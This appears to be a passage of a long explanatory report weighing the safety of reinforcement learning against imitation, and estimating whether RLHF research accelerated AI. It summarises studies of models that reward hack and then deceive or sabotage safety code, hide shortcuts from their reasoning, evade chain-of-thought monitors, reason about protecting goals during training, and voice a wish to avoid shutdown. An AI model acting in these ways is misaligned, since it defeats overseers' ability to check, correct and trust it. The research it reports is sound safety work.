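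An example with invented numbers compares the effect of losing research time with the effect of changing how risky the models are. Suppose a certain level of ability carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster when models reach it by imitation, and each year of safety research lowers that risk by 2 percentage points. If reinforcement learning gets models to that level three months early, the lost research time adds half a point. If it also makes the models themselves riskier, raising the starting risk to 13 per cent, that adds 3 points, six times as much as the lost time. If it instead makes them safer, lowering the starting risk to 8 per cent, the 2-point reduction outweighs the half point added by the lost time.

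### Why imitation looked safer

In 2022 and 2023, some safety researchers hoped to get useful work from models that had only learned to predict text. For example, a researcher might write the opening of an excellent paper on AI safety and let a base model continue it. Several people argued for this approach and against RLHF in comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), an essay defending his own work on RLHF.

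A good predictor of human text mostly writes the kind of thing people write. RLHF moves the model away from that, with effects that are hard to foresee. One commenter gave the example of training a model to be polite. Real people are often impolite, so the model ends up describing a world where people are polite, and nobody knows how else that world differs from the real one.

Optimising for reward also makes a model steer towards a goal. OpenAI trained a model to write text with a positive tone, and it ended up turning any text it received into a description of a wedding party. Some commenters feared that stronger models would pursue harmful goals in the same way. A 2022 Anthropic paper had already found that models trained with more RLHF expressed a stronger desire to avoid shutdown.

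Another commenter argued that prediction corrects itself. Suppose some goal inside a base model led it to give a word a probability of 30 per cent where the true figure is 10. That slant would raise the average loss at that point by

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) ≈ 0.12

and further pretraining would tend to remove it. A base model can write convincing lines for a villain without having the villain's aims. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a slant that earns reward gets stronger.

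A reward model also learns from far less data than pretraining uses, and it picks up whatever biases the labellers had.

### Comparing models that are equally useful

Christiano thought imitation probably wasn't safer than reinforcement learning when the resulting models were equally useful, though he was uncertain. A base model that rambles is safe partly because it isn't very useful. A fair comparison needs two models that can do the same work, and getting a base model to do that work also means optimizing it heavily.

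One way to get more ability from a model trained by imitation is to prompt it with the claim that a brilliant future AI wrote the text. The model then predicts what such an AI would write, and that AI may not be friendly. Christiano considered such prompting far less safe than training a model on demonstrations that people write in a laboratory.

A base model can also produce reward hacking when someone selects its answers by score, for example by drawing a thousand attempts and keeping the one with the highest score. If the model uses a trick that fools the scorer in one attempt out of a thousand on average, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the thousand will include it, and that attempt may well score highest. But selection doesn't change the model, whereas reinforcement learning can train it to use the trick regularly.

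Christiano also argued that supervised fine-tuning causes almost all the changes that his critics blamed on RLHF. A model trained to imitate polite demonstrations stops describing the world as it is, just like a model trained on ratings. One critic accepted that the argument applied to both methods, but worried more about RLHF because developers would probably scale it up much further. That prediction proved right for reinforcement learning in general, as the compute that xAI used for Grok 4 shows.

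He did share one of the worries, that a model trained on people's ratings will probably try to produce whatever gets high ratings, even by manipulating the raters. He was also concerned about a model with ambitious goals of its own that does well in training only because this serves those goals. But imitation could also favour such a model, because the model could predict text accurately for the same reason.

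Reinforcement learning can also remove bad behaviour by giving it low scores, whereas demonstrations only show a model what to do. Microsoft's Bing chatbot was hostile to some users in early 2023, and one commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. Others blamed poor transcripts, so the case is weak evidence that imitation itself was at fault. Kaplan notes that laboratories now use reinforcement learning to teach models to be honest and harmless, as well as to write code.

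The line between the two methods isn't sharp, either. For one of its GPT-3.5 models, OpenAI took outputs that people had rated highly and trained the model to imitate them. The commenters disagreed about whether this was reinforcement learning. If the developer keeps every output that is good enough, the model learns to write a typical one of those, and training doesn't push it further. GRPO does push it further, because an attempt that scores above the rest of its group always gets a positive advantage. Much of the supposed danger comes from this continuing push towards the highest score, which a developer can weaken or strengthen.

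Christiano suspected that the differences in risk were small and thought that measuring them would take experiments.

### How cheating spreads

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic environments whose checkers could be fooled. At about the point in training when it learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive, sabotage and cooperate with malicious people in tests, although the training had never rewarded any of these. When the researchers had it work on code for safety research, it tried to undermine that work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary RLHF then made it behave well in conversation, but problems remained when it worked as an agent.

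In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The wider misbehaviour therefore seems to come largely from cheating that the model recognises as forbidden, which may teach it that it is a rule-breaker in general.

Imitation can have a similar effect. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model on examples of insecure code, using supervised fine-tuning with no reward. The model then gave dangerous advice and suggested crimes in conversations unrelated to code. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user was asking for insecure code for a class, the effect disappeared, much as permission had removed it at Anthropic. In a follow-up,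 training on 19th-century names for birds led a model to express 19th-century opinions.

The same essay describes a more recent Anthropic study (Qi and colleagues, August 2026) that found much less spread from reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a version of Claude, which they called "Hacker Opus", on the worst environments they could find. Many tasks in such environments are faulty or impossible, so they mainly reward cheating. Hacker Opus cheated freely, including in a replica of the conditions under which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But on tests that involved no hacking, benchmark or grading, it behaved no worse than ordinary Opus. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It dropped such refusals only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

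| | Training | Where the bad behaviour spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evans and colleagues | Imitation of insecure code | Unrelated conversations |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Reinforcement learning that rewards cheating | Deception and sabotage, mostly in work as an agent |
| Qi and colleagues | Reinforcement learning that rewards cheating | Other tasks with a grader |

It isn't clear why the two Anthropic studies had such different results. Hacker Opus may have had better training in good behaviour, or it may have been better at distinguishing graded tasks from everything else. Its narrower misbehaviour is only somewhat less worrying, because a malicious user can present almost anything as a graded task.

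Of the three failures, the one produced by imitation spread furthest beyond the original fault, so these results don't support the idea that reinforcement learning is especially prone to turning a specific fault into a general one. But reinforcement learning does find faults more easily. Evans and colleagues had to put the insecure code into the training data, where a developer could have seen it. A model trained by reinforcement learning can discover a trick that nobody wrote down, and the attempt where it does so may be one of millions that go unread.

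Faulty tasks make a model much more likely to learn to cheat. On an impossible task, the model can earn a reward only by cheating. If it cheats successfully in one attempt out of a group of 16 and fails in the others, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +3.87, so a single example strongly reinforces cheating. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and that there is evidence flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

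### Behaviour that shapes its own training

Penalties can cause problems, just as rewards can. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a mistake in one of Google's training runs. Google meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

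This is expected, given how reinforcement learning assigns credit. The penalty made the model less likely to write that it was taking a shortcut, but did much less to discourage the shortcut itself, which could still lead to a rewarded answer. The model therefore learned not to mention shortcuts, and anyone judging it by its reasoning would have thought it had improved. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

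Imitation could also teach a model to leave shortcuts out of its stated reasoning, if the reasoning in its training data left them out too. But a developer might notice that in the data. In Google's case, the model's behaviour changed during training, while the obvious measure of success improved.

The finished Argon model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests Google designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

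Reinforcement learning also gives a model some influence over what it learns, because the model trains on its own attempts instead of the fixed text used in pretraining. Suppose a model has a goal that its developers would like to remove, but it gives the answer they want in all eight attempts because it expects that a wrong answer would lead them to change the goal. All the rewards are then equal, so the update doesn't change the goal.

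Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, found signs of this kind of reasoning in the Chinese model GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasons, without being prompted to, about how its actions in training will shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. This is evidence that a model can reason about its training in this way, but much weaker evidence that such reasoning has ever protected a goal.

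Even so, this risk is harder to produce by imitation alone, because a model that learns from fixed demonstrations can't change them by acting differently, though it might understand its situation just as well.

### A limit on pretraining loss

The comparison now matters in practice because OpenAI has proposed limiting pretraining. In the company's post on pretraining loss, Pachocki suggests that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought.

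He favours loss because he thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining. He expects more of them once loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, though he can't predict what kind. He also expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained, which would make today's methods of checking their alignment less reliable. At the rate METR measured for 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a rush of further advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would progress fast enough for developers to use them all.

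Kaplan welcomes OpenAI's data but thinks loss is a poor basis for a limit. According to 凤凰网, a developer could avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing, by changing its training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on loss alone would also leave laboratories free to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intend).

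A limit on loss would give laboratories a strong incentive to improve their models without lowering loss. A limit set between the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. A laboratory at the limit could also keep improving its models as Anthropic improved its Fable models in the summer of 2026, with little change in loss.

The two proposals overlap, because Pachocki also wants "other measurements". Zvi thinks loss leaves out at least half of what matters but is still highly useful. Kaplan would also measure models' ability after all their training, their ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, all of which would reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. He wants outside auditors inside the laboratories to check the results.

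Anthropic also appears to think pretraining can be risky. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that in late November the company delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself.

### Misalignment in larger models

Kaplan's case gets some support from automated misalignment scores that Anthropic published with its recent models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists the scores, which fall as the pretrained model gets larger (lower is better):

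| | Misalignment score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The total fall is 16 per cent, and more than half of it comes between Sonnet and Opus. If anything, the more useful models here were better behaved. This is evidence against the view that a larger base model is more dangerous because it can do more.

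It is much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because all four models were trained that way and Anthropic may have used more of it on the larger ones. A larger model may also understand its instructions better, or learn more from the same training in good behaviour. A direct test of Kaplan's claim would compare two equally capable models, one with a large base and little reinforcement learning, and the other with a small base and a lot of it. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o1 are roughly such a pair, with similar scores on Anthropic's capability index, but comparing how often they misbehave would also reflect other differences in their training.

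Kaplan warns that test awareness complicates the trend. A larger model may be better at recognising a test, and so may score better without behaving any better in real use. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon was much more aware of tests than earlier Gemini models. It quotes Argon reasoning that it must not use a certain hack because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. Argon made the right choice, but its reason might not apply when no one would write a paper about its behaviour.

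Tests can also make models look worse behaved than they are in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often engage in "metagaming", or reasoning about how an evaluator will judge them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Part of the difference may be that a model tries to get around a warning it takes to be part of a puzzle, though it would obey the same warning in real work. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, which is a reason to give some weight to Anthropic's ranking, though less to the exact scores.

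Reinforcement learning may make models more aware that they are being tested. Pachocki expects this awareness to grow as pretraining improves, but a model that has practised on huge numbers of graded tasks may also learn to look for the grader. Hacker Opus behaved differently depending on whether it could see a grader. If heavier reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to grading, it would also make misalignment scores less trustworthy, including any that laboratories use to decide whether that training is safe.

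### Reasoning that stays inside the model

There is a case for worrying more about pretraining than about reinforcement learning. A stronger base model gets further with the computation it does for each token, so it may solve in one step a problem for which a weaker model has to write out its reasoning. That leaves less reasoning for a chain-of-thought monitor to check.

According to IT之家, Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without showing it in the chain of thought. He adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote there when asked to. A smaller base model with more reinforcement learning might need to write out more of its reasoning, which would make it easier to monitor even if it were more inclined to cheat.

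That advantage depends on the written reasoning being honest, and Google's mistake shows that reinforcement learning can also damage that honesty. Developers can avoid this mistake by keeping penalties away from the reasoning, as Google says it does. The effect of a better base model seems harder to avoid, since needing fewer written steps is part of what makes the model better.

Kaplan proposes scaling up separate monitoring models in proportion to the models they watch. He thinks they could still catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as escaping from a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation. A monitor can look for these in a model's actions, even if the model writes nothing about them.

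Results from Argon suggest that monitoring the reasoning also still has some value. Zvi reports that Argon's chain of thought is readable by default, and that the model can often defeat a monitor when it has a motive to, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does. For now, then, the model most needs to write down its reasoning on the tasks where hiding it would be most worrying. As pretraining improves, models will probably need to write down less reasoning for any given task, so Pachocki wants a successor to these monitors before developers cross the first limit.

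## Did safety researchers speed up AI by developing RLHF?

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano published a defence of his earlier work on RLHF at the company. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that this work had helped make ChatGPT a success and had therefore sped up AI. Both men gave numerical estimates of the effect.

### Why Christiano wanted human feedback

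Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge how much they would like the consequences of a model's actions, then train the model to act in ways they rate highly. He first wrote about this in 2015. He expected simple versions to fail, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it could do irreparable harm. He hoped to do better with methods such as iterated amplification, in which a person handles a hard task by splitting it up and giving the parts to AI assistants.

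All these methods need a model that can learn from a small amount of expensive human judgement. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to before 2017 thought this was impractical, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong if it worked. He developed RLHF to show that it was practical and to get people working on its flaws.

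When Christiano joined OpenAI full time in 2017, he considered testing the idea with feedback from a program. His manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. Their 2017 paper described the simulated robot that learned to do a backflip.

Christiano wanted a version of RLHF for language models by the first half of 2018. He built a prototype with Alec Radford in mid-2017 using LSTMs, an older type of neural network, but the results didn't justify scaling it up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then. He was more convinced that language models were the right systems to work on, and he wanted to go beyond RLHF to debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. In 2018 he started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project in 2019. GPT-2 was still in development, so the team had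 to build much of its own infrastructure for large language models.

Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over. The team's next paper, on summarising text, made the method look ready for use in products. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is very pessimistic about alignment, praised that paper for measuring how the method breaks down when a model is trained too hard against its reward model. Some of the team began applying RLHF to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe eventually led that effort, which produced InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to work on theory, and Jan Leike replaced him.

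ChatGPT also grew out of WebGPT, a model that used a web browser to answer questions, according to *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history by Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who specialised in reinforcement learning, worked on WebGPT and argued for it on safety grounds, roughly that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several safety researchers joined the project. A colleague on the reinforcement learning team recalls telling them that the safety argument was a poor one. One researcher described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web" because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing.

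Safety researchers developed RLHF and helped turn it into a product, but it's much less clear how long AI would have taken to reach the same point without them.

### What Habryka and Christiano disagreed about

| | Habryka | Christiano |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why ChatGPT succeeded | Mostly RLHF | A chat format, easy public access, and surprise at how good language models had become |
| The same product without RLHF | Much harder to build and control | Nearly as successful, if trained on good example dialogues |
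| Whether others would have developed RLHF | No sign of it at laboratories without ties to OpenAI's safety researchers | Yes, once it mattered commercially |
| Delay to advanced AI without ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | 1 to 4 weeks |

Habryka thought RLHF solved a commercial problem. Earlier chatbots had said offensive or controversial things, and he believed this would have been much harder to prevent with example dialogues alone. Christiano replied that OpenAI almost certainly used example dialogues too. He thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their base models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

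Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion. Christiano at first called this totally unreasonable. He argued that if one product gets credit for $10 billion, then the founding of OpenAI, the invention of the transformer, the release of GPT-3 and Google's decisions must get similar credit, and the total would be far larger than the actual variation in investment.

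Christiano later pointed out a flaw in this objection himself. When causes are independent, their variances add up, not their effects. If investment varies with a standard deviation of $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Causes that depend on each other can also each deserve full credit for the same result. If two founders would each have given up without the other, the company depended on each of them.

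### From ten billion dollars to weeks

Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside large technology companies. He guessed that about half of this could vary from year to year, and that about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 per cent of that, which Habryka thought was reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

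Ten billion dollars is between 2 and 5 per cent of all AI investment. If progress were proportional to investment, spending that much extra for one year would bring between 1.0 and 2.6 weeks of extra progress. But returns usually diminish. If each extra 1 per cent of investment brings only 0.5 per cent more progress, the gain is between 0.5 and 1.3 weeks.

Christiano's guesses were similar. He estimated a speedup of less than a week if the extra investment lasted one year, and one to two weeks for a general increase of 2 to 5 per cent. He estimated one to four weeks for the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT.

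Habryka thought each new dollar would speed up AI three to five times as much as the average dollar, because more of the new money would go directly towards general AI. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of 1 to 2 weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka reached 8 to 16 weeks by also allowing for further investment and for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies.

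The first row of the next table assumes spending of $10 billion out of $350 billion, the middle of Habryka's range, over one year with the diminishing returns described above. Each later row changes one assumption.

| | Progress gained |
| --- | --- |
| Starting case | 0.7 weeks |
| Total investment is $500 billion | 0.5 weeks |
| Total investment is $200 billion | 1.3 weeks |
| Total investment is $50 billion | 5.2 weeks |
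| The new money counts five times as much | 3.7 weeks |
| The increase lasts five years | 3.7 weeks |

The $50 billion figure is another commenter's guess at how much the big companies were investing in total. The commenter doubted that companies could spend as much as Habryka thought. If each of four large companies invested $50 billion, at $900,000 per employee including equipment, each would be paying for about 55,000 people, out of a total workforce of only about 100,000 to 200,000.

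Combining that figure with the full fivefold weighting would be a mistake. Habryka gave the new money extra weight because much of what he counted as AI investment did little for general AI, and a smaller total probably already leaves out some of that spending.

The answer changes by a factor of 2.5 across Habryka's range for total investment, and his weighting can change it by a factor of five. But all the rows assume that ChatGPT's $10 billion would never have arrived otherwise, which Christiano disputed. He thought people had underestimated language models and would have realized this eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out.

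GPT-4 came out about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If the boom had started then, the delay to advanced AI would have been shorter than 15 weeks, just as with a late start on reasoning models:

delay to advanced AI = delay to the boom × (1 − old pace/new pace)

If the boom made progress 30 per cent faster, starting it 15 weeks later would delay advanced AI by about 3.5 weeks. If it doubled the pace, the delay would be 7.5 weeks. Even at double the pace, Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks would require the boom to have started 32 weeks later, well after GPT-4. How long people would have kept underestimating language models therefore matters more than the amount of money.

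The boom grew far larger than either man's figures. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. The $10 billion figure was much too low if ChatGPT caused all of that, but if improving models would have set off the boom anyway, ChatGPT only changed when it started. The size of the boom doesn't show which explanation is right.

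The estimates so far are of ChatGPT's effect, and RLHF deserves credit for only part of it. Habryka thought it deserved at least half, which would be about 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano didn't give a share, but if RLHF accounts for 10 per cent of his estimate of one to four weeks, it brought advanced AI forward by 0.7 to 2.8 days. If supervised training would have worked equally well, RLHF's share is zero regardless of the other assumptions.

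In a footnote added long after the essay, Christiano made a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress in that period by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is 4.4 days. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not in the top ten.

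### Would example dialogues have been enough?

Two OpenAI models come closest to a direct comparison of RLHF with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning, apparently on outputs that people had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference.

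Users disagreed about which models were a big improvement. One who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, and a less clear one from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. Another had run small Turing tests with text-davinci-002 and found its dialogue unimpressive, then found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out.

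The comparison mostly tests the reinforcement learning step, because text-davinci-002 had probably already learned from human ratings. It therefore can't show how good a chatbot would have been without human feedback. The two models may also have had different pretraining data. I think the comparison is fair evidence that reinforcement learning improved ordinary answers only a little, but weak evidence about how ChatGPT would have done without any of the RLHF research.

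It may also be better to compare the worst answers than ordinary ones. One commenter suggested that RLHF helps only modestly with giving good answers and more with avoiding bad ones. Avoiding bad answers matters little to someone who asks for five drafts and keeps the best, but it matters a great deal to a large company offering a chatbot to the public, especially when users try to provoke bad answers.

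Habryka accepted the guess that Microsoft had trained its early Bing chatbot without RLHF. He called the result economically unviable and predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, noting that Bing repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, though they also had no RLHF. Bing could also search the web, and some users tried to plant material for it to find. Even if the guess about its training was right, one poor product doesn't show what good supervised training could have achieved.

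Ngo relies more on InstructGPT. Labellers preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, which Ngo says had supervised fine-tuning. If it had, the result would be strong evidence that the reinforcement learning step helped. But the InstructGPT paper reported this result for the original GPT-3, without that fine-tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations.

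Beth Barnes, who founded METR, raised another problem: OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please labellers and then had labellers judge it. Ngo first said that this didn't change much, but later accepted that the real advantage could be much smaller than the apparent hundredfold.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." He was comparing RLHF models with raw base models, which were not compelling to talk to. His remark is good evidence that a chatbot needed some training after pretraining, but it doesn't show that the training had to be RLHF.

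Christiano is probably right that OpenAI could have released a popular chatbot without the reinforcement learning step, and Habryka is probably right that such a chatbot would have been harder to control. How much that would have hurt ChatGPT depends on how many embarrassing answers users and investors would have tolerated. The public showed a lot of interest in Bing's chatbot even while it was misbehaving.

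### Would somebody else have developed it?

Habryka's best evidence is that RLHF didn't appear independently. Anthropic was the only laboratory besides OpenAI that he knew had its own RLHF system, and much of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind also used RLHF for a chatbot called Sparrow in 2022, but Irving led that work after moving there from OpenAI. So all three laboratories drew on the same small group of people.

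This is weaker evidence than it looks, because RLHF had little commercial value until base models were good enough to make useful assistants. Christiano says his team did the work before then, and that others would have done it once it mattered commercially. He names Schulman as the most likely person to have done so. Schulman already specialised in reinforcement learning, turned to language models after GPT-3, and liked to build useful things.

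Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this. Neither could test his view, because once OpenAI had published its methods, any lab that adopted RLHF could have been copying OpenAI.

Hassabis recalls expecting RLHF to fail at DeepMind because it seemed too easy, though his team went ahead anyway. This gives Habryka's view some support. DeepMind had some of the world's best reinforcement learning researchers, yet its leader's doubts suggest that even a simple idea could have gone untried there for a while. But the recollection shows only that Hassabis was sceptical, and a lab can change course quickly when a competitor's product succeeds.

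A rival chatbot was much closer to being ready than an independent RLHF programme. Amodei says Anthropic had a usable version of Claude before ChatGPT came out but held it back for fear of accelerating the race. If OpenAI had also waited, the public might have discovered chatbots through another company within months. Ngo points out that the likely competitors also had safety researchers who justified their work by saying that someone else would do it anyway. Each of them could have been right about their own choice while the group as a whole sped up AI progress a lot.

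It therefore matters a great deal whose work one imagines removing:

| Imagined change | Estimated delay to advanced AI | Source of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano does none of his 2017–2020 work | A few days | Christiano |
| OpenAI doesn't release ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | Christiano |
| OpenAI doesn't release ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | Habryka |
| The whole safety community refuses to advance AI capabilities | At most 24 to 48 months | A commenter on Ngo's essay |

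The last estimate covers much more than RLHF, and the commenter gave no calculation for it. But Christiano could have sped up AI by only a few days even if the whole community sped it up by many months, because the people most likely to have replaced him were in the same community.

The work also did less good if others would soon have developed RLHF anyway. If they would have done so a year later, Christiano's team gave safety researchers only one extra year of experience with it. Christiano accepts this, and says the main effect of most science is to get things done sooner.

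He also admits that he misjudged how soon the extra time would be useful. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with quite small models, but they needed models about 100 times as large. He considers this the best argument that the early work had little impact, since researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime.

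Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how people can supervise capable AI, still thinks RLHF was the right first step. If debate had seemed to work without a simpler method to compare it with, nobody could have known whether the arguments helped or the human ratings alone produced the result.

Christiano was judging his own career, and Ngo finds his essay defensive. Ngo complains that the original version didn't mention ChatGPT, which had launched only two months earlier. Marks thinks most of the essay's arguments hold up. Habryka also had a position to defend, since he had spent two years arguing that RLHF would remove a commercial obstacle, but having made this argument before ChatGPT's success counts in his favour.

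### The language models underneath

Christiano thought his critics could make a much better case that safety researchers had done harm by pointing to their help in training large language models instead of their work on RLHF. But the two were hard to separate at OpenAI, because the people who wanted to use human feedback also wanted models that could understand it.

Ngo quotes Amodei as saying in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving recalled that his team struggled to get models to follow instructions, then decided to make the models stronger. Amodei led the work to scale up GPT-3, arguing in part that better safety research needed more capable models. Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2.

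Irving then took this view of language models to DeepMind, where senior researchers doubted that a system could become very intelligent from text alone. Ngo cites Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which says that Irving's arrival tipped the balance. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

This probably mattered more than the choice between RLHF and example dialogues, because every later language model needed a strong base. But safety researchers didn't start the trend. Google researchers invented the transformer for ordinary language processing, and Radford's work on pretraining at OpenAI had nothing to do with alignment. RLHF was one of several reasons for building larger models, and it's hard to say how much more slowly OpenAI would have scaled up without it.

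### Did reasoning models depend on RLHF?

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation cited his "foundational work" on RLHF when it announced the appointment. In his *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* (2026), Christiano worries about a newer use of reinforcement learning, in which developers train agents to get as much reward as they can. He thinks this could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three years.

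Much of the reward for such agents comes from programs that check their work, as in RLVR. If RLHF led to RLVR, its effect on AI progress could be larger than anything Habryka and Christiano discussed in 2023. The rough estimate given earlier for reasoning models implies that each month's delay in starting this kind of training delays advanced AI by about 0.57 months. If RLHF brought RLVR forward by six months, it brought advanced AI forward by about 3.4 months, or 15 weeks. That is close to the top of Habryka's range for ChatGPT.

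RLVR drew on earlier work on RLHF. The RLHF teams at OpenAI built early software for applying reinforcement learning to large language models, and learned how to keep such training from going wrong. Schulman developed PPO, the algorithm used for text-davinci-003, and DeepSeek's GRPO modifies PPO. Tulu 3 also based its version of RLVR directly on the RLHF objective.

RLVR might still have developed without RLHF, even though it inherited something from it. Schulman and his colleagues tested PPO on simulated robots and video games, so the algorithm came from ordinary reinforcement learning research. Rewards from exact rules are older than RLHF, and AlphaZero learned only from these. DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero without a model of human preferences. RLVR is in some ways simpler than RLHF, since the developer doesn't have to collect ratings.

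Base models probably limited the timing of reasoning models more than RLHF did. According to Pachocki, OpenAI started on reasoning training because GPT-4 could use a chain of thought. OpenAI released o1 about 18 months after GPT-4. Experience with RLHF could have shortened that period, because OpenAI already had the software and people who knew how to use it. Otherwise, its reinforcement learning researchers would have had to build the tools first, and companies without such researchers might have taken longer.

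OpenAI has published too little about how it developed o1 to show how much time this saved. A few months seems more likely than several years, because the algorithm, the idea of exact rewards and people who knew how to use both all existed outside RLHF. If the time saved was three months, RLHF brought advanced AI forward by about seven weeks through RLVR, on top of whatever it added through ChatGPT.

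## How should a safety researcher count the speed-up from their own work?

Christiano's guess that his early work brought powerful AI forward by a few days doesn't settle whether he should have done it. That also depends on how much safer the work made AI, and on what people would have done with the extra days. A single comparison covers all of this:

net benefit = risk removed − (days of speed-up × value of a day)

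Risk is the probability of a disaster, in percentage points. The value of a day is how far that probability falls if the world gets one more day to prepare. Nobody can measure these quantities well, but most disagreements about whether safety researchers should work on reinforcement learning are about one of them.

### The cost of 0.7 days

Suppose a researcher's work speeds up AI progress by 0.1 per cent for two years. Every later milestone then arrives about 0.7 days sooner (730 days × 0.001). Suppose also that each year of safety research lowers the risk of disaster by 2 percentage points, which is an invented figure. Losing a day of that research raises the risk by 2/365, or about 0.0055 points, so the speed-up adds about 0.004 points, a 1 in 25,000 chance of disaster. The work is worth doing if it removes more risk than that.

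This bar is harder to clear than it may sound, because one person's contribution to safety is also small. If 1,000 people do the safety research, the average researcher lowers the risk by 0.002 points a year. Over two years that comes to 0.004 points, which exactly cancels the risk added by the speed-up. So if extra time is valuable only because safety researchers use it, a researcher does net good when their share of all safety progress is larger than the fraction by which they speed up AI.

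Few people can speed up a whole field by 0.1 per cent. Christiano guessed that his own effect was only a few tenths of a per cent, and the figure for most safety researchers must be far lower.

The cost changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Days of speed-up | Cost in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.73 | 0.004 |
| The work is central and raises the pace by 2 per cent | 14.6 | 0.080 |
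| Others would have sped AI up the same way three months later | 0.09 | 0.0005 |
| Only one year is left, and a day is worth five times as much | 0.37 | 0.010 |

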